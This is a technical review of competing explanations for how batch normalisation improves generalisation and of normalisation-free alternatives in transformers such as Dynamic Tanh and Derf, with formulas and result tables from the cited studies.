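Batch normalisation had been in wide use for three years when Santurkar and colleagues tested the internal covariate shift explanation in 2018, and many papers already treated that explanation as settled. *Normalization Propagation* (2016), for example, credits Ioffe and Szegedy with identifying an important problem and proposes another technique to remove it.

Ali Rahimi compared the practice of deep learning to alchemy in a speech at the 2017 NeurIPS conference, where he was accepting an award for earlier work, and used the internal covariate shift explanation as a central example. In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, Lipton and Steinhardt (2018) argued that Ioffe and Szegedy wrote about internal covariate shift as if stating technical facts, but defined the key terms too loosely for the claims to be true or false. Later authors repeated the speculation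 as common knowledge. Bjorck and colleagues also remarked that such a vague notion is hard to falsify, and Santurkar and colleagues had to define the term themselves before they could measure it.

The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) partly defends the explanation. It concedes that the explanation seems to be wrong and that the name is misleading, because the drift inside a network is very different from covariate shift. But it considers the claim no worse than thousands of equally vague ones in the field's literature. Lipton and Steinhardt also admitted making the same mistake in their own work. This excuses Ioffe and Szegedy more than it excuses the field. In their paper, Ioffe and Szegedy also gave the scale-invariance argument, with the correct formula for the gradient, and said that the precise effect on gradients needed further study. The speed-up they measured didn't depend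 on the explanation.

The criticism seems to have done some good. Santurkar and colleagues cite Rahimi's speech, which he wrote with Ben Recht, and thank both men for comments on a draft. But *Multitask Multimodal Self-Supervised Learning for Medical Images* (2025) still gives the old explanation, presenting internal covariate shift as a problem that requires lower learning rates, and describes a new training procedure meant to solve it.

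## What batch normalisation adds to accuracy on unseen data

Batch normalisation can raise test accuracy without improving the fit to the training data, as it did in the small Inception network that Zhang, Bengio and colleagues trained. Researchers have proposed several explanations: noise from the random make-up of the batches, larger learning rates, a limit on the size of the outputs, a drift towards flatter minima, and a limit on how steeply the learned function can change. More than one may contribute. Researchers can tell them apart by removing the layer and seeing what has to replace it.

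### Noise from the batch

Batch normalisation makes an image's activations depend on the other images in its batch. An activation of 4 becomes −0.34 in the batch (2, 4, 9), where the mean is 5 and the standard deviation is 2.94, but +1.22 in the batch (2, 4, 3), where the mean is 3 and the standard deviation is 0.82. A ReLU applied next would output zero in the first batch and 1.22 in the second for the same image. Because each image appears in a different batch in every epoch, training favours weights that classify it correctly across this range of values.

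Larger batches produce less noise. The mean of $M$ independent values has $1/M$ times the variance of a single value, so after normalisation the random shift has a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{M}$. That is 0.18 for a batch of 32 and 0.03 for a batch of 1,024. In a convolutional network the layer also averages over all positions in the image, which reduces the noise further.

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Understanding Regularization in Batch Normalization*, worked out how this noise changes the training objective. Let $\bar h$ be the activation after normalisation with the true mean and standard deviation and multiplication by the learned scale $\gamma$. Using the batch mean instead adds a random term $\xi$ with mean zero and variance $\gamma^2/M$. Expanding the loss to second order gives

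$$\mathbb{E}\,[\ell(\bar h + \xi)] \approx \ell(\bar h) + \frac{\gamma^2}{2M}\,\ell''(\bar h)$$

Where the curvature of the loss is positive, the noise therefore acts as a penalty on $\gamma^2$. Luo and colleagues proved a theorem of this form for a single layer with ReLU. The batch mean contributes a coefficient of at most $1/(2M)$, which is larger for units with larger outputs and so discourages reliance on a few strongly active units. The batch standard deviation contributes a second coefficient, also proportional to $1/M$, which penalises large gradients and correlations between units. Although this penalty is not written into the loss, it changes the expected training objective, so it counts as explicit regularisation.

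*Batch Normalization Explained* (Balestriero and Baraniuk, 2022) describes the same noise geometrically. A ReLU unit after batch normalisation (with the shift $\beta$ at zero) switches on where the weighted sum of its inputs exceeds the batch mean. The points where the two are equal form a flat boundary in the layer's input space. The mean differs from batch to batch, so this boundary jitters, and so does the network's decision boundary. A training image close to the decision boundary falls on the wrong side in some batches, so weights that keep such images further away give a lower loss. Balestriero and Baraniuk argue that the jitter widens the margin between the training images and the decision boundary and reduces overfitting, much as dropout does.

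If noise is important, the benefit should shrink as batches grow. But it can't keep increasing as batches get smaller, because too much noise makes training fail. Luo and colleagues cite an ImageNet experiment in which training diverged with batches of two. In 2017, Hoffer, Hubara and Soudry proposed a way round the dependence on batch size, in a paper on why networks trained with large batches often generalise worse. Their method, ghost batch normalisation, splits a large batch into small groups and normalises each group with its own statistics. This restores the noise of small batches while the gradient still averages over the large one.

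The theory predicts how the noise depends on batch size, but not how much the noise raises test accuracy. Luo and colleagues found no useful formula for deep networks, where the noise in one layer depends on the noise in earlier layers.

### Larger learning rates

Bjorck and colleagues attributed most of the better test accuracy to the larger learning rates that batch normalisation permits. They modelled the difference between a step of SGD and a step along the full gradient. With a learning rate of $\alpha$ and a batch of $|B|$ examples, the expected squared difference satisfies

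$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\alpha\nabla \ell - \alpha\nabla_{\text{SGD}}\|^2 \le \frac{\alpha^2}{|B|}\,C$$

where $C$ measures how much the gradients of single examples vary. In this bound, raising the learning rate tenfold has the same effect as making the batch a hundred times smaller. Earlier work had found that training with large batches, and so with little noise, tends to end in sharp minima that generalise poorly. Bjorck and colleagues inferred that large learning rates help by adding noise that keeps training out of such minima.

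Their measurements support part of this. When they trained the normalised network at the plain network's learning rate of 0.0001, the gap between training and test accuracy was much wider than at 0.1. The architecture was the same in both runs, so the lower learning rate, with the longer schedule it required, must have caused the wider gap. They could not make the same comparison for the plain network, because it diverged at 0.1.

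A better initialisation makes the missing comparison possible. Zhang, Dauphin and Ma (2019), in *Fixup Initialization*, started from the observation that one SGD step changes all the branches of a residual network in ways that push its output in similar directions. The changes add up, so each of $L$ branches should contribute only about $1/L$ of the total. Fixup achieves this with three rules:

1. Set the last layer of every branch, and the final classification layer, to zero.
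2. Initialise the other layers in the usual way, but multiply the weights inside the branches by $L^{-1/(2m-2)}$, where $m$ is the number of layers per branch.
3. Add a trainable multiplier to each branch and a single trainable bias before each layer and activation function.

With 100 branches of two layers each, the factor in the second rule is 0.1. The method resembles SkipInit, which De and Smith introduced a year later. At a learning rate of 0.1, Fixup networks with up to 10,000 layers matched batch-normalised ones in test accuracy after the first epoch.

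Zhang, Dauphin and Ma trained a 110-layer Fixup network on CIFAR-10 at the same learning rate as the batch-normalised version. It converged as fast, but its test error was higher. They attributed the difference to a regularising effect of batch normalisation, since optimisation no longer seemed to be the obstacle. With suitable extra regularisation, Fixup networks matched well-tuned normalised networks on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

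Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2022), in *On the Maximum Hessian Eigenvalue and Generalization*, also trained VGG-11, a small convolutional network, with and without batch normalisation at a range of learning rates. Test accuracy often differed greatly between the two versions at the same rate. With large batches, higher learning rates improved test accuracy in normalised networks but not in plain ones. Larger learning rates therefore explain part of the gain from batch normalisation, but they seem to have their full effect only with the layer or some substitute for it.

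### The size of the outputs

Dauphin and Cubuk (2021), in *Deconstructing the Regularization of BatchNorm*, looked for the missing regulariser in the last stage of the network. The final layer of a classifier multiplies a vector of features, the embedding, by a weight matrix to produce one score per class. Suppose batch normalisation acts just before the embedding. Each normalised value $\hat x_i$ has mean 0 and variance 1, so after scaling and shifting its mean square is

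$$\mathbb{E}\,[(\gamma_i \hat x_i + \beta_i)^2] = \gamma_i^2 + \beta_i^2$$

If $\gamma_i = 0.5$ and $\beta_i = 0.2$, the mean square of component $i$ over a batch is $\gamma_i^2 + \beta_i^2 = 0.29$ after batch normalisation, whatever the lower layers compute. Weight decay on $\gamma$ and $\beta$ therefore limits the size of the embedding directly. (In the paper, an activation function follows, which at its initial setting only halves the values.) Without normalisation, the size depends on every layer below, and ordinary weight decay doesn't control it well.

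To test whether this matters, Dauphin and Cubuk removed batch normalisation and added one of three penalties to the loss. The first is on the mean squared size of the embedding, and the second is on the mean squared size of the class scores. The third, the standardising penalty, pushes the mean of every intermediate activation towards 0 and the variance towards 1. All the networks without batch normalisation used Fixup initialisation, so poor initialisation can't account for the differences. The ImageNet network was a 50-layer residual network (ResNet-50), and the others were 28-layer wide residual networks. SVHN is a set of photographed house numbers. The "corrupted" column shows results for the CIFAR-10 networks on images with 15 kinds of distortion, including noise and blur, at several strengths.

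| Version | ImageNet | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No batch normalisation | 73.1% | 95.5% | 94.9% | 82.8% |
| Batch normalisation | 75.7% | 96.9% | 96.1% | 82.8% |
| Standardising penalty | 74.7% | – | 95.0% | 83.4% |
| Class-score penalty | 76.0% | 96.5% | 95.5% | 84.1% |
| Embedding penalty | 76.0% | 96.5% | 95.5% | 84.1% |

On ImageNet, networks trained with either output penalty instead of batch normalisation were slightly more accurate than networks with batch normalisation. The lead of 0.3 points comes from two runs per version and a tuned penalty strength, so it is safer to call the results equal. The best learning rate was 0.1 for both kinds of network, so the penalised networks did not need a different rate to match the accuracy of batch normalisation. On CIFAR-10, the penalties closed only half the gap.

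Batch normalisation improved accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images by 1.2 points and on corrupted ones not at all, whereas the output penalties improved both. Better accuracy on new data from the same source evidently doesn't guarantee better accuracy on distorted data. (Adversarial changes, which someone designs to cause errors, raise separate problems.)

The standardising penalty did little for accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images. Training became unstable unless the penalty was very weak, so Dauphin and Cubuk concluded that the experiment may show only that a penalty is a poor way to standardise activations, not that standardising the intermediate layers is unimportant.

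The training curves also fit the output-size explanation. Networks with and without batch normalisation improved at similar speeds at first, and the accuracy gap opened later, while the plain networks' embeddings and class scores grew much larger. When the researchers strengthened the embedding penalty, the plain networks' accuracy rose, and it came close to the normalised network's once the embeddings were about the same size. Matching the size of the class scores instead gave much worse results. Embedding size therefore seems to matter more than class-score size, although penalising either one reduces both.

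In another experiment, Dauphin and Cubuk kept only one batch normalisation layer, at the embedding. With Fixup, this ImageNet network reached 74.9% accuracy, recovering 1.8 of the 2.6 points that the full set of layers adds. Without Fixup, it still reached 73.8%, even though the values entering that layer had a norm of about 180,000 at the start of training. Bjorck and colleagues had also recovered about two thirds of the gain with one batch normalisation layer at the end of the network, but they compared it against a badly initialised network, so their result doesn't separate the layer's effect on initialisation from its effect on the outputs.

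The penalty also helps networks that already have batch normalisation, which weakens these comparisons. On EfficientNet-B8, a larger ImageNet model that uses batch normalisation throughout, the embedding penalty raised accuracy from 84.3% to 85.2%, about as much as dropout did. The ResNet-50 comparison tested batch normalisation alone against a penalty that might have improved the normalised network too, so equal accuracy doesn't prove that both work in the same way.

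Dauphin and Cubuk also tested ResNet-50 networks trained without dropout by randomly removing half of the features at test time. Accuracy fell by 22.8 points in the plain network, 18.5 with the embedding penalty and 11.0 with batch normalisation. The penalty reproduced only about a third of the extra tolerance that batch normalisation provides, which suggests that the two differ.

### Sharpness and weight decay

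The experiments so far used random batches for training. *Understanding the Generalization Benefit of Normalization Layers* (Lyu, Li and Arora, 2022) studies full-batch gradient descent, in which every step uses the whole training set. This removes the noise from batch statistics and sampled gradients, so any benefit must have another source.

Sharpness is how steeply the loss rises when the weights move slightly away from a minimum. The usual measure is the largest curvature of the loss in any direction. In a scale-invariant network, larger weights alone reduce this curvature, so Lyu and colleagues rescale the weight vector to length 1 before measuring it, and call the result spherical sharpness.

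Their theory applies once the training loss is nearly at its minimum. The gradients are then small, so weight decay shrinks the weights and the effective learning rate rises. As in the earlier one-weight example, training is stable only while this rate stays below 2 divided by the curvature. If the spherical sharpness is 50, steps begin to overshoot when the effective learning rate reaches 0.04. The weights then oscillate across the valley, and the larger gradients on its sides lengthen the weight vector, which lowers the effective rate again. Lyu and colleagues proved that during this oscillation the weights also drift along the valley floor towards flatter regions. If the sharpness falls to 40, the limit rises to 0.05, weight decay pushes the effective rate up again, and the drift continues.

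A VGG-11 network trained on CIFAR-10 with weight decay, and with batch normalisation after every linear layer, reached 100% training accuracy after about 680 steps, when its test accuracy was 69.1%. Over about the next 47,000 steps, the spherical sharpness kept falling and test accuracy rose to 72.0%. Training then became unstable for a while, and test accuracy eventually reached 84.3%. Without either batch normalisation or weight decay, the effect disappeared.

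Lyu and colleagues found the same in a much smaller problem. They took a 50 × 50 matrix built from two independent patterns (a rank-2 matrix), revealed 32% of its entries and trained a model with batch normalisation to fill in the rest. Nothing in the model limited the number of patterns it could use. After about 2,000 steps, the sharpness began to fall rapidly, the solution became simpler, and the test loss dropped from 1.12 to 0.013.

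For linear regression with batch normalisation, gradient descent with weight decay provably finds the exact fit with the smallest norm. Ordinary weight decay also favours this solution, because it penalises the norm. With batch normalisation, the preference comes from oscillations during gradient descent, so it is a form of implicit regularisation.

This is strong evidence that batch normalisation and weight decay can together narrow the gap between training and test accuracy after the network classifies every training image correctly. It is weaker evidence that falling sharpness explains the whole improvement. About 12 of the 15 points came after training became unstable, while the theorem describes a gradual drift with a small learning rate. The proof also assumes a smooth loss and scale invariance in all the weights, and doesn't cover SGD.

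Kaur, Cohen and Lipton's results appear to directly contradict the theory of Lyu and colleagues. At most learning rates, their VGG-11 networks had nearly the same sharpness with and without batch normalisation, despite large differences in test accuracy. But they measured ordinary sharpness, which full-batch gradient descent tends to bring to about 2 divided by the learning rate in many kinds of network. Two networks trained at the same rate would then end up about equally sharp, whatever their other differences. The finding does rule out ordinary sharpness as the reason normalised networks generalise better. Spherical sharpness could still be the reason, but it has no meaning for a network without normalisation, whose output changes when its weights grow. The theory can therefore explain why a normalised network improves with longer training, but it can't directly explain why that network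 generalises better than one without normalisation.

More recent evidence suggests that sharpness matters mainly in combination with the size of the outputs. In *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained many networks with varied settings and compared them in pairs. Whenever one network was both less sharp and less complex than the other, they checked whether it also had the smaller generalisation gap. They measured complexity in several ways, including the overall size of the class scores.

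Predictions that combined the size of the scores with the rise in loss under fairly large random changes to the weights failed in at most 3.4% of pairs for ResNet-18 and VGG-13 on CIFAR-10, with or without batch normalisation. Sharpness measured very close to the minimum was much less reliable. In ResNet-18 networks without normalisation, combining this sharpness with the norm of the weights gave the wrong order in 49.5% of pairs, no better than guessing.

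These are correlations, so they don't show that smaller outputs cause better generalisation, but they are consistent with the experiments of Dauphin and Cubuk, who changed the outputs directly. Wide residual networks are an exception in both sets of results. For one such network on CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes, the same combination failed in 1.7% of pairs with batch normalisation and 31.3% without it. Dauphin and Cubuk's penalties closed only part of the gap in these networks.

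### A limit on how steep the function can be

In *The Hidden Power of Normalization Layers in Neural Networks*, Than (2025) proposes that normalisation helps by reducing the Lipschitz constant of the learned function. A function with a small Lipschitz constant changes little between a training example and a similar new one, so its loss on the two should be similar. Than uses this idea to prove a bound on the generalisation gap that centres on the Lipschitz constant of the loss around the training examples.

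At inference, batch normalisation divides each activation by its standard deviation $\sigma$. In a network of $K$ layers whose activation functions never enlarge differences, the Lipschitz constant with respect to the input is at most

$$\prod_{k=1}^{K} \frac{\|W_k\|}{\sigma_k}$$

Here $\|W_k\|$ is the largest factor by which the weight matrix of layer $k$ can stretch a vector, and $\sigma_k$ is the smallest standard deviation in that layer. Than's version combines all the standard deviations of a layer into one norm, which gives a looser bound. If every $\sigma_k$ is 4, each normalisation layer divides the bound by 4, and ten of them divide it by about a million. This is the exponential reduction that Than's subtitle, "Exponential Capacity Control", refers to.

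The result depends on the standard deviations being large. If every $\sigma_k$ is 0.25, each layer multiplies the bound by 4, so ten layers make it about a million times larger. Than tested the assumption by training a ResNet-18 and a plain ten-layer network on CIFAR-10. The variances were small at the start of training, when normalisation would have made the function steeper, but then grew well beyond 1 in several layers. For ResNet-18, which has 20 normalisation layers, Than estimated a total reduction by a factor of about $10^{25}$.

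That figure is less impressive than it looks because the standard deviations depend on the weights. Doubling $W_k$ doubles both $\|W_k\|$ and $\sigma_k$ and leaves their ratio unchanged, so large standard deviations may only reflect large weights. The reduction is relative to a network with the same weights and no normalisation, but training without normalisation would have produced different weights. Than also reports that the product of the weight norms in ResNet-18 can reach about $10^{50}$. Dividing by $10^{25}$ still leaves a bound of $10^{25}$, which is too large to constrain test error.

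The learned scale parameter $\gamma$ can also undo the reduction. The slope of a normalisation layer is $\gamma/\sigma$, so a layer with $\sigma = 4$ and $\gamma = 4$ has a slope of 1 and reduces nothing. Than leaves the scale and shift out of the analysis and acknowledges this as a limitation. Fixing $\gamma$ at 1 wouldn't guarantee a flatter function either. Balestriero and Baraniuk proved that the next layer's weights and the shift can absorb any non-zero $\gamma$, so the network can represent the same functions without it. For example, multiplying the final layer's weights by 1,000 makes the function 1,000 times steeper, even with every normalisation layer still in place.

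Capacity control therefore needs something else to keep the scales and the final weights small, such as weight decay. With that, the argument comes close to Dauphin and Cubuk's explanation, which concerns a quantity they could measure and change. Cheng and colleagues also tested the product of the weight norms as a measure of complexity. When combined with sharpness measured close to the minimum, it gave the wrong order for 54.0% of pairs of ResNet-18 networks with batch normalisation. This product leaves out the division by $\sigma$, so the result doesn't test Than's bound, but it shows that multiplying norms across layers can be a poor guide to generalisation.

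### How much of the gain other methods can reproduce

Dauphin and Cubuk's experiments allow a rough estimate of how much of the improvement can be achieved without batch normalisation. The table compares both methods with the Fixup network that has neither.

| Dataset | Gain from batch normalisation | Gain from output penalty | Share reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 2.6 points | 2.9 points | all |
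| SVHN | 1.4 points | 1.0 point | 71% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.2 points | 0.6 points | 50% |

The baseline for these shares is a network that already trains well. Compared with a deep residual network with standard initial weights and no normalisation, the gain from batch normalisation would be much larger, and better initialisation would reproduce much of it. The remaining gap also varies between studies. De and Smith's SkipInit network came within 0.1 points of batch normalisation on ImageNet at a batch size of 256, while Dauphin and Cubuk's Fixup network was 2.6 points behind. The training recipes differ, so neither figure is a general estimate.

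In 2021, Brock, De and colleagues also removed batch normalisation from large image classifiers, which they called normaliser-free ResNets. These networks rescale the residual branches and the weights, and limit the size of the gradients relative to the weights. They also use strong regularisation, including dropout, data augmentation and stochastic depth, which skips randomly chosen residual blocks during training. Like the Fixup results, this suggests that removing batch normalisation requires separate replacements for its effects on optimisation and on generalisation.

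Batch normalisation is therefore not necessary for good generalisation on ImageNet, at least for ResNet-50. On the two smaller datasets, the output penalties do not explain 0.4 to 0.6 points of the accuracy gain. Batch noise is a plausible source, since regularisation tends to matter more when training data are scarce, but Dauphin and Cubuk did not test whether adding similar noise to the penalised networks would close the gap.

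## Layer normalisation in transformers, and training without it

Language models process text as a sequence of tokens, each a word or part of a word. They use layer normalisation or RMSNorm, which rescale each token's vector separately, and hardly ever use batch normalisation.

### One token at a time

Batch normalisation would average each component (channel) of these vectors over every token in the batch. In a model that learns to predict the next token, the average used at position 5 would then include tokens from position 6 onwards, giving the network information during training that the attention mask is meant to hide. Those later tokens don't exist yet when the trained model generates text. Layer normalisation avoids this problem because it normalises each token using only that token's own values.

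Layer normalisation adds no batch noise, so the noise penalty that Luo and colleagues derived for batch normalisation does not apply to it. If layer normalisation improves generalisation, it must do so in some other way, for instance by permitting larger learning rates or controlling the size of the outputs.

### Before or after the branch

A transformer block has two residual branches, one for attention and one for a small feed-forward network that treats each token separately. The original transformer normalised after adding the branch to the skip connection (post-norm), while most later models normalise the branch's input (pre-norm):

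$$\text{post-norm: } x \leftarrow \mathrm{LN}(x + F(x)), \qquad \text{pre-norm: } x \leftarrow x + F(\mathrm{LN}(x))$$

A pre-norm model has one more normalisation layer at the very end, before it computes its predictions.

The placement of layer normalisation changes the gradients at the start of training. Suppose the input and the output of every branch have variance 1. After 48 branches, the vector that reaches the final layer of a pre-norm model has variance 49, so normalisation divides both the vector and the gradient flowing back by 7. In a post-norm model of any depth, the last normalisation layer receives a vector of variance 2 and divides by only 1.4, so the gradients in the last layers are about five times larger. At the full learning rate, the first steps can then be large enough to derail training. Post-norm models therefore usually need a learning-rate warm-up, which starts with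 a very small rate and raises it over the first few thousand steps.

Post-norm also normalises the skip connection in every block. *Subcritical Signal Propagation at Initialization in Normalization-Free Transformers* (Alekseev, 2026) cites earlier findings that this can make gradients vanish exponentially on their way back to the early layers, and that pre-norm trains reliably across a wider range of settings.

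A drawback of pre-norm is that the vector on the skip connection keeps growing with depth, so each later branch changes it proportionally less, as in De and Smith's analysis of residual networks. In very deep models, some layers may end up doing almost nothing. Peri-LN, a recent variant, limits this growth by normalising both before and after each branch. Pre-norm also weakens scale invariance. The weights inside a branch act on a vector that has already been normalised, so doubling one matrix changes the output. The output stays the same only if everything that feeds the skip connection is rescaled by the same factor.

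*Bounded Hyperbolic Tangent* (Byun, Choi and colleagues, January 2026) still described pre-norm as the de facto standard for large language models, often with RMSNorm. Some models also normalise the queries and keys inside attention.

### Dynamic Tanh

In *Transformers without Normalization*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025) plotted the output of layer normalisation layers against their input in three trained transformers (for image classification, image generation and speech). In the early layers, the points lay roughly on a straight line. In many deeper layers, they formed an S-shaped curve like the hyperbolic tangent, $\tanh$. About 99% of the points lay in the nearly straight middle part, and the curve flattened out for a few extreme values.

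Layer normalisation is linear within each token, but the S shape appears across tokens because each has its own standard deviation, which is large when the token contains an extreme value. Take a vector of 100 channels, 99 of which have squares that add up to 396. If the last channel is 2, RMSNorm turns it into 1. If it is 20, the output is 7.1, and if it is 200, the output is 9.95. The output can never exceed $\sqrt{100} = 10$ because a larger value also increases the divisor.

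Stollenwerk (2025), in *On the Mathematical Relationship Between Layer Normalization and Dynamic Activation Functions*, made this exact for a vector of $C$ channels by separating channel $i$ from the rest:

$$y_i = \sqrt{C}\,\frac{x_i}{\sqrt{S_i + x_i^2}}, \qquad S_i = \sum_{k \ne i} x_k^2$$

Replacing $S_i$ with a constant gives a function of $x_i$ alone, with an S shape. To obtain $\tanh$ instead, Stollenwerk started from the derivative of RMSNorm, ignored the influence of each channel on the others and treated the length of the vector as a constant $1/\alpha$. What remains is

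$$\frac{dy_i}{dx_i} = \alpha\sqrt{C}\left(1 - \frac{y_i^2}{C}\right), \qquad \text{with solution } y_i = \sqrt{C}\tanh(\alpha x_i)$$

So $\tanh$ is a cruder approximation to RMSNorm than the first function. Stollenwerk trained no networks with either.

Dynamic Tanh (DyT), the replacement that Zhu and colleagues proposed, is

$$\mathrm{DyT}(x) = \gamma\tanh(\alpha x) + \beta$$

Here $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are the usual learned scale and shift for each channel, and $\alpha$ is a single learned number per layer. DyT computes no statistics, but $\alpha$ closely tracks the inverse of the activations' standard deviation during training. A DyT layer therefore still adjusts to the size of its input, but it does so slowly, as $\alpha$ is learned, and by the same amount for every token.

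With unchanged training settings, DyT raised the ImageNet accuracy of the vision transformer ViT-B from 82.3% to 82.5% and that of the larger ViT-L from 83.1% to 83.6%. LLaMA models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, trained with DyT on 200 billion tokens, had training losses within 0.01 of those with RMSNorm and the same average scores on 15 tasks. For the language models, though, Zhu and colleagues had to add a learned multiplier after the first layer and tune the starting value of $\alpha$. The best values were 0.8 in the attention layers and 0.2 elsewhere for the smallest model, and 0.2 and 0.05 for the largest.

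A ViT-B with $\alpha x$ in place of $\tanh(\alpha x)$, which removes the flattening, reached 61.0% accuracy and then diverged. Fixup and SkipInit, initialisation methods that nearly match batch normalisation in convolutional networks, also fell well short on ViT-B, reaching 77.2% and 74.1% even after a search over learning rates. Replacing batch normalisation with DyT in a ResNet-50 lowered accuracy from 76.2% to 68.9% with the original training settings.

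These experiments show that a transformer can train well without computing normalisation statistics for each token. They are weaker evidence about generalisation, because the LLaMA losses are training losses and the gains on image tasks are small.

### What a replacement needs in order to train

In *Stronger Normalization-Free Transformers*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025) looked for a better function than $\tanh$. They began by altering S-shaped functions one property at a time, training a ViT-B with each version and measuring its accuracy on ImageNet.

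| Property | Change | Still trains | Fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centred on zero | Shift the curve sideways or vertically | by 1 (81.6–82.1%) | by 2 |
| Limited growth | Let the output grow without bound | as $\ln(x^2+1)$ (82.1%) | as $x^{2/3}$ or $x$ |
| Responsive near zero | Make the output zero between $-\lambda$ and $\lambda$ | $\lambda = 2$ (about 81%) | $\lambda = 3$ |
| Monotonic | Use humps or waves | all versions (80.7–81.6%) | none |

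The shift results are for the error function, described below. The growth rates are for positive $x$ and are mirrored for negative $x$. Chen and colleagues recommend functions that are bounded and monotonic, but neither property is necessary for training. Unbounded functions can train if they grow slowly enough, and non-monotonic functions, which have humps, train but do worse. Functions that grow too fast don't limit the variance of the activations, and the gradients are very large from the start. Bjorck and colleagues found the same kind of failure in convolutional networks without batch normalisation.

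Chen and colleagues then compared 16 functions that have all four properties. The best was the error function, which is the cumulative distribution of a Gaussian stretched to run from −1 to 1. They call the resulting layer Derf:

$$\mathrm{Derf}(x) = \gamma\,\mathrm{erf}(\alpha x + s) + \beta, \qquad \mathrm{erf}(x) = \frac{2}{\sqrt{\pi}}\int_0^x e^{-t^2}\,dt$$

The shift $s$ is another learned number. On ViT-B, Derf reached 82.8% accuracy. The candidates also included the function that Stollenwerk derived as the exact element-wise counterpart of RMSNorm. It reached 82.3%, the same as layer normalisation and lower than both $\tanh$ and $\mathrm{erf}$, so Derf's accuracy evidently doesn't come from imitating normalisation closely.

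### Weaker fit, better test results

Chen and colleagues measured each network's training loss in evaluation mode to find out whether Derf helps a network fit its training data or generalise. The table shows these losses beside the test results. DiT models generate images, and their score is the FID, a distance between generated and real images. The wav2vec models process speech, and HyenaDNA and Caduceus process DNA. Lower values are better, except for percentages.

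| Model | Training loss, normalised | Training loss, Derf | Training loss, DyT | Test result, normalised | Test result, Derf | Test result, DyT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 0.2623 | 0.2681 | 0.2714 | 82.3% | 82.8% | 82.5% |
| ViT-L | 0.2034 | 0.2066 | 0.2083 | 83.1% | 83.8% | 83.6% |
| DiT-B | 0.1531 | 0.1533 | 0.1535 | 64.93 | 63.23 | 63.94 |
| DiT-L | 0.1501 | 0.1510 | 0.1518 | 45.91 | 43.94 | 45.66 |
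| DiT-XL | 0.1432 | 0.1436 | 0.1440 | 19.94 | 18.92 | 20.83 |
| wav2vec 2.0 Base | 1.8509 | 1.8821 | 1.8946 | 1.95 | 1.93 | 1.95 |
| wav2vec 2.0 Large | 1.8241 | 1.8563 | 1.8641 | 1.92 | 1.90 | 1.91 |
| HyenaDNA | 1.1297 | 1.1526 | 1.1631 | 85.2% | 85.7% | 85.2% |
| Caduceus | 0.8917 | 0.9129 | 0.9203 | 86.9% | 87.3% | 86.9% |
| GPT-2 | 2.9478 | 2.9702 | 2.9822 | 2.94 | 2.94 | 2.97 |

The normalised network fits the training data best in all ten models, yet Derf has the better test result in nine and ties on GPT-2. Chen and colleagues conclude that point-wise functions, which treat every activation separately, generalise better. They hypothesise that Derf's rigidity limits overfitting, since it applies the same curve to all activations, whereas normalisation adapts to the activations it receives. None of their experiments varies rigidity by itself.

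The speech models give the best evidence that Derf improves generalisation, because their training and test losses are in the same units. For the Base model, the generalisation gap is about 0.10 with layer normalisation and 0.05 with Derf. Like a regulariser, Derf raises the training loss, here by 0.03, but shrinks the gap by more, so the test loss falls. The Large model shows nearly the same pattern.

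GPT-2 fits this explanation less well. The normalised model's training loss of 2.9478 is no lower than its validation loss of 2.94, so there is no measurable overfitting for Derf to reduce. A validation set slightly easier than the training text could hide a small gap. However, the model has 124 million parameters and processed about 147 billion tokens, so it had little opportunity to overfit. The tie also came after extra tuning, in which Chen and colleagues tried several starting values of $\alpha$ for Derf and kept the one with the best validation loss.

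For the vision transformers, the higher training loss may not mean more misclassified images, since cross-entropy also depends on how confident the predictions are. Training accuracy would help settle this, but the paper reports only losses. For the image generators, more than the normalisation layer differs, because Chen and colleagues kept the standard zero initialisation for the normalised DiT models and removed it for the others, which it harmed. They also measured the DiT training losses on only 100 batches, so a difference as small as 0.1531 against 0.1533 is hard to interpret.

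The margins are small. Derf's training losses are 0.1% to 2.4% higher, and its 0.5-point lead on ViT-B amounts to 250 of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. The paper doesn't report how much results vary between repeated runs. Chen and colleagues also chose $\mathrm{erf}$ because it did best on ViT-B, DiT-B and DiT-L, so those three scores probably overstate its advantage. The leads on the other models can't come from that selection, and they all favour Derf.

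Derf therefore probably generalises slightly better than normalisation in some of these settings, but the reason is still unclear. Derf may just be a mild regulariser that the normalised networks lacked. Within each model size, the ViT networks all used the same amount of random layer-skipping, and tuning it separately for each version might have removed the difference. Comparing checkpoints at equal training loss would also help explain the result. In the table, layer normalisation gives a better fit to the training data but shows no sign of improving generalisation.

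### Changing the amount of data

If point-wise functions act as regularisers, they should help most where data are scarce. *When Does Removing LayerNorm Help?* (Verma, 2026) tested this with DyT on GPT-2-style models. The table shows validation losses for a model with 64 million parameters after 5,000 training steps, averaged over three runs. The number of passes over the training data is calculated from the batch size.

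| Training tokens | Passes through the data | Layer normalisation | DyT | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 164 | 9.38 | 6.82 | −27.3% |
| 10 million | 16 | 4.26 | 4.51 | +5.9% |
| 50 million | 3.3 | 3.67 | 4.39 | +19.7% |
| 118 million | 1.4 | 3.63 | 4.31 | +18.8% |

With a million tokens, the normalised model memorised the text and reached a training loss of 0.12, while the DyT model stopped at 2.47. DyT roughly halved the generalisation gap, from 9.2 to 4.3. With 118 million tokens there was little overfitting to prevent, and DyT only worsened the fit. Adding dropout at a rate of 0.5 to the normalised model raised its loss by about as much as DyT did.

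Verma attributes this to saturation. When $\alpha x$ exceeds about 2 in size, $\tanh$ is nearly flat, so differences between inputs almost vanish from its output. Saturation affected 49% of activations with a million tokens and 23% with 118 million.

The results support the regularisation account, with reservations. A loss of 6.82 is still very poor (assigning equal probability to every token would give 10.8), and the normalised model might have beaten DyT if training had stopped before it memorised the text. DyT's advantage also disappeared as the models grew, and at 3.78 billion parameters DyT was 1.7% worse, even though larger models should overfit a million tokens more easily and so benefit more. Finally, 5,000 steps is a short run, and some of DyT's penalty with more data may reflect slow training or a poor value of $\alpha$, since raising $\alpha$ reduced the penalty.

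Still, the pattern resembles the one in Chen and colleagues' models. Their vision transformers trained on the same images for 300 epochs and improved with Derf, while GPT-2, which showed no measurable overfitting, did not.

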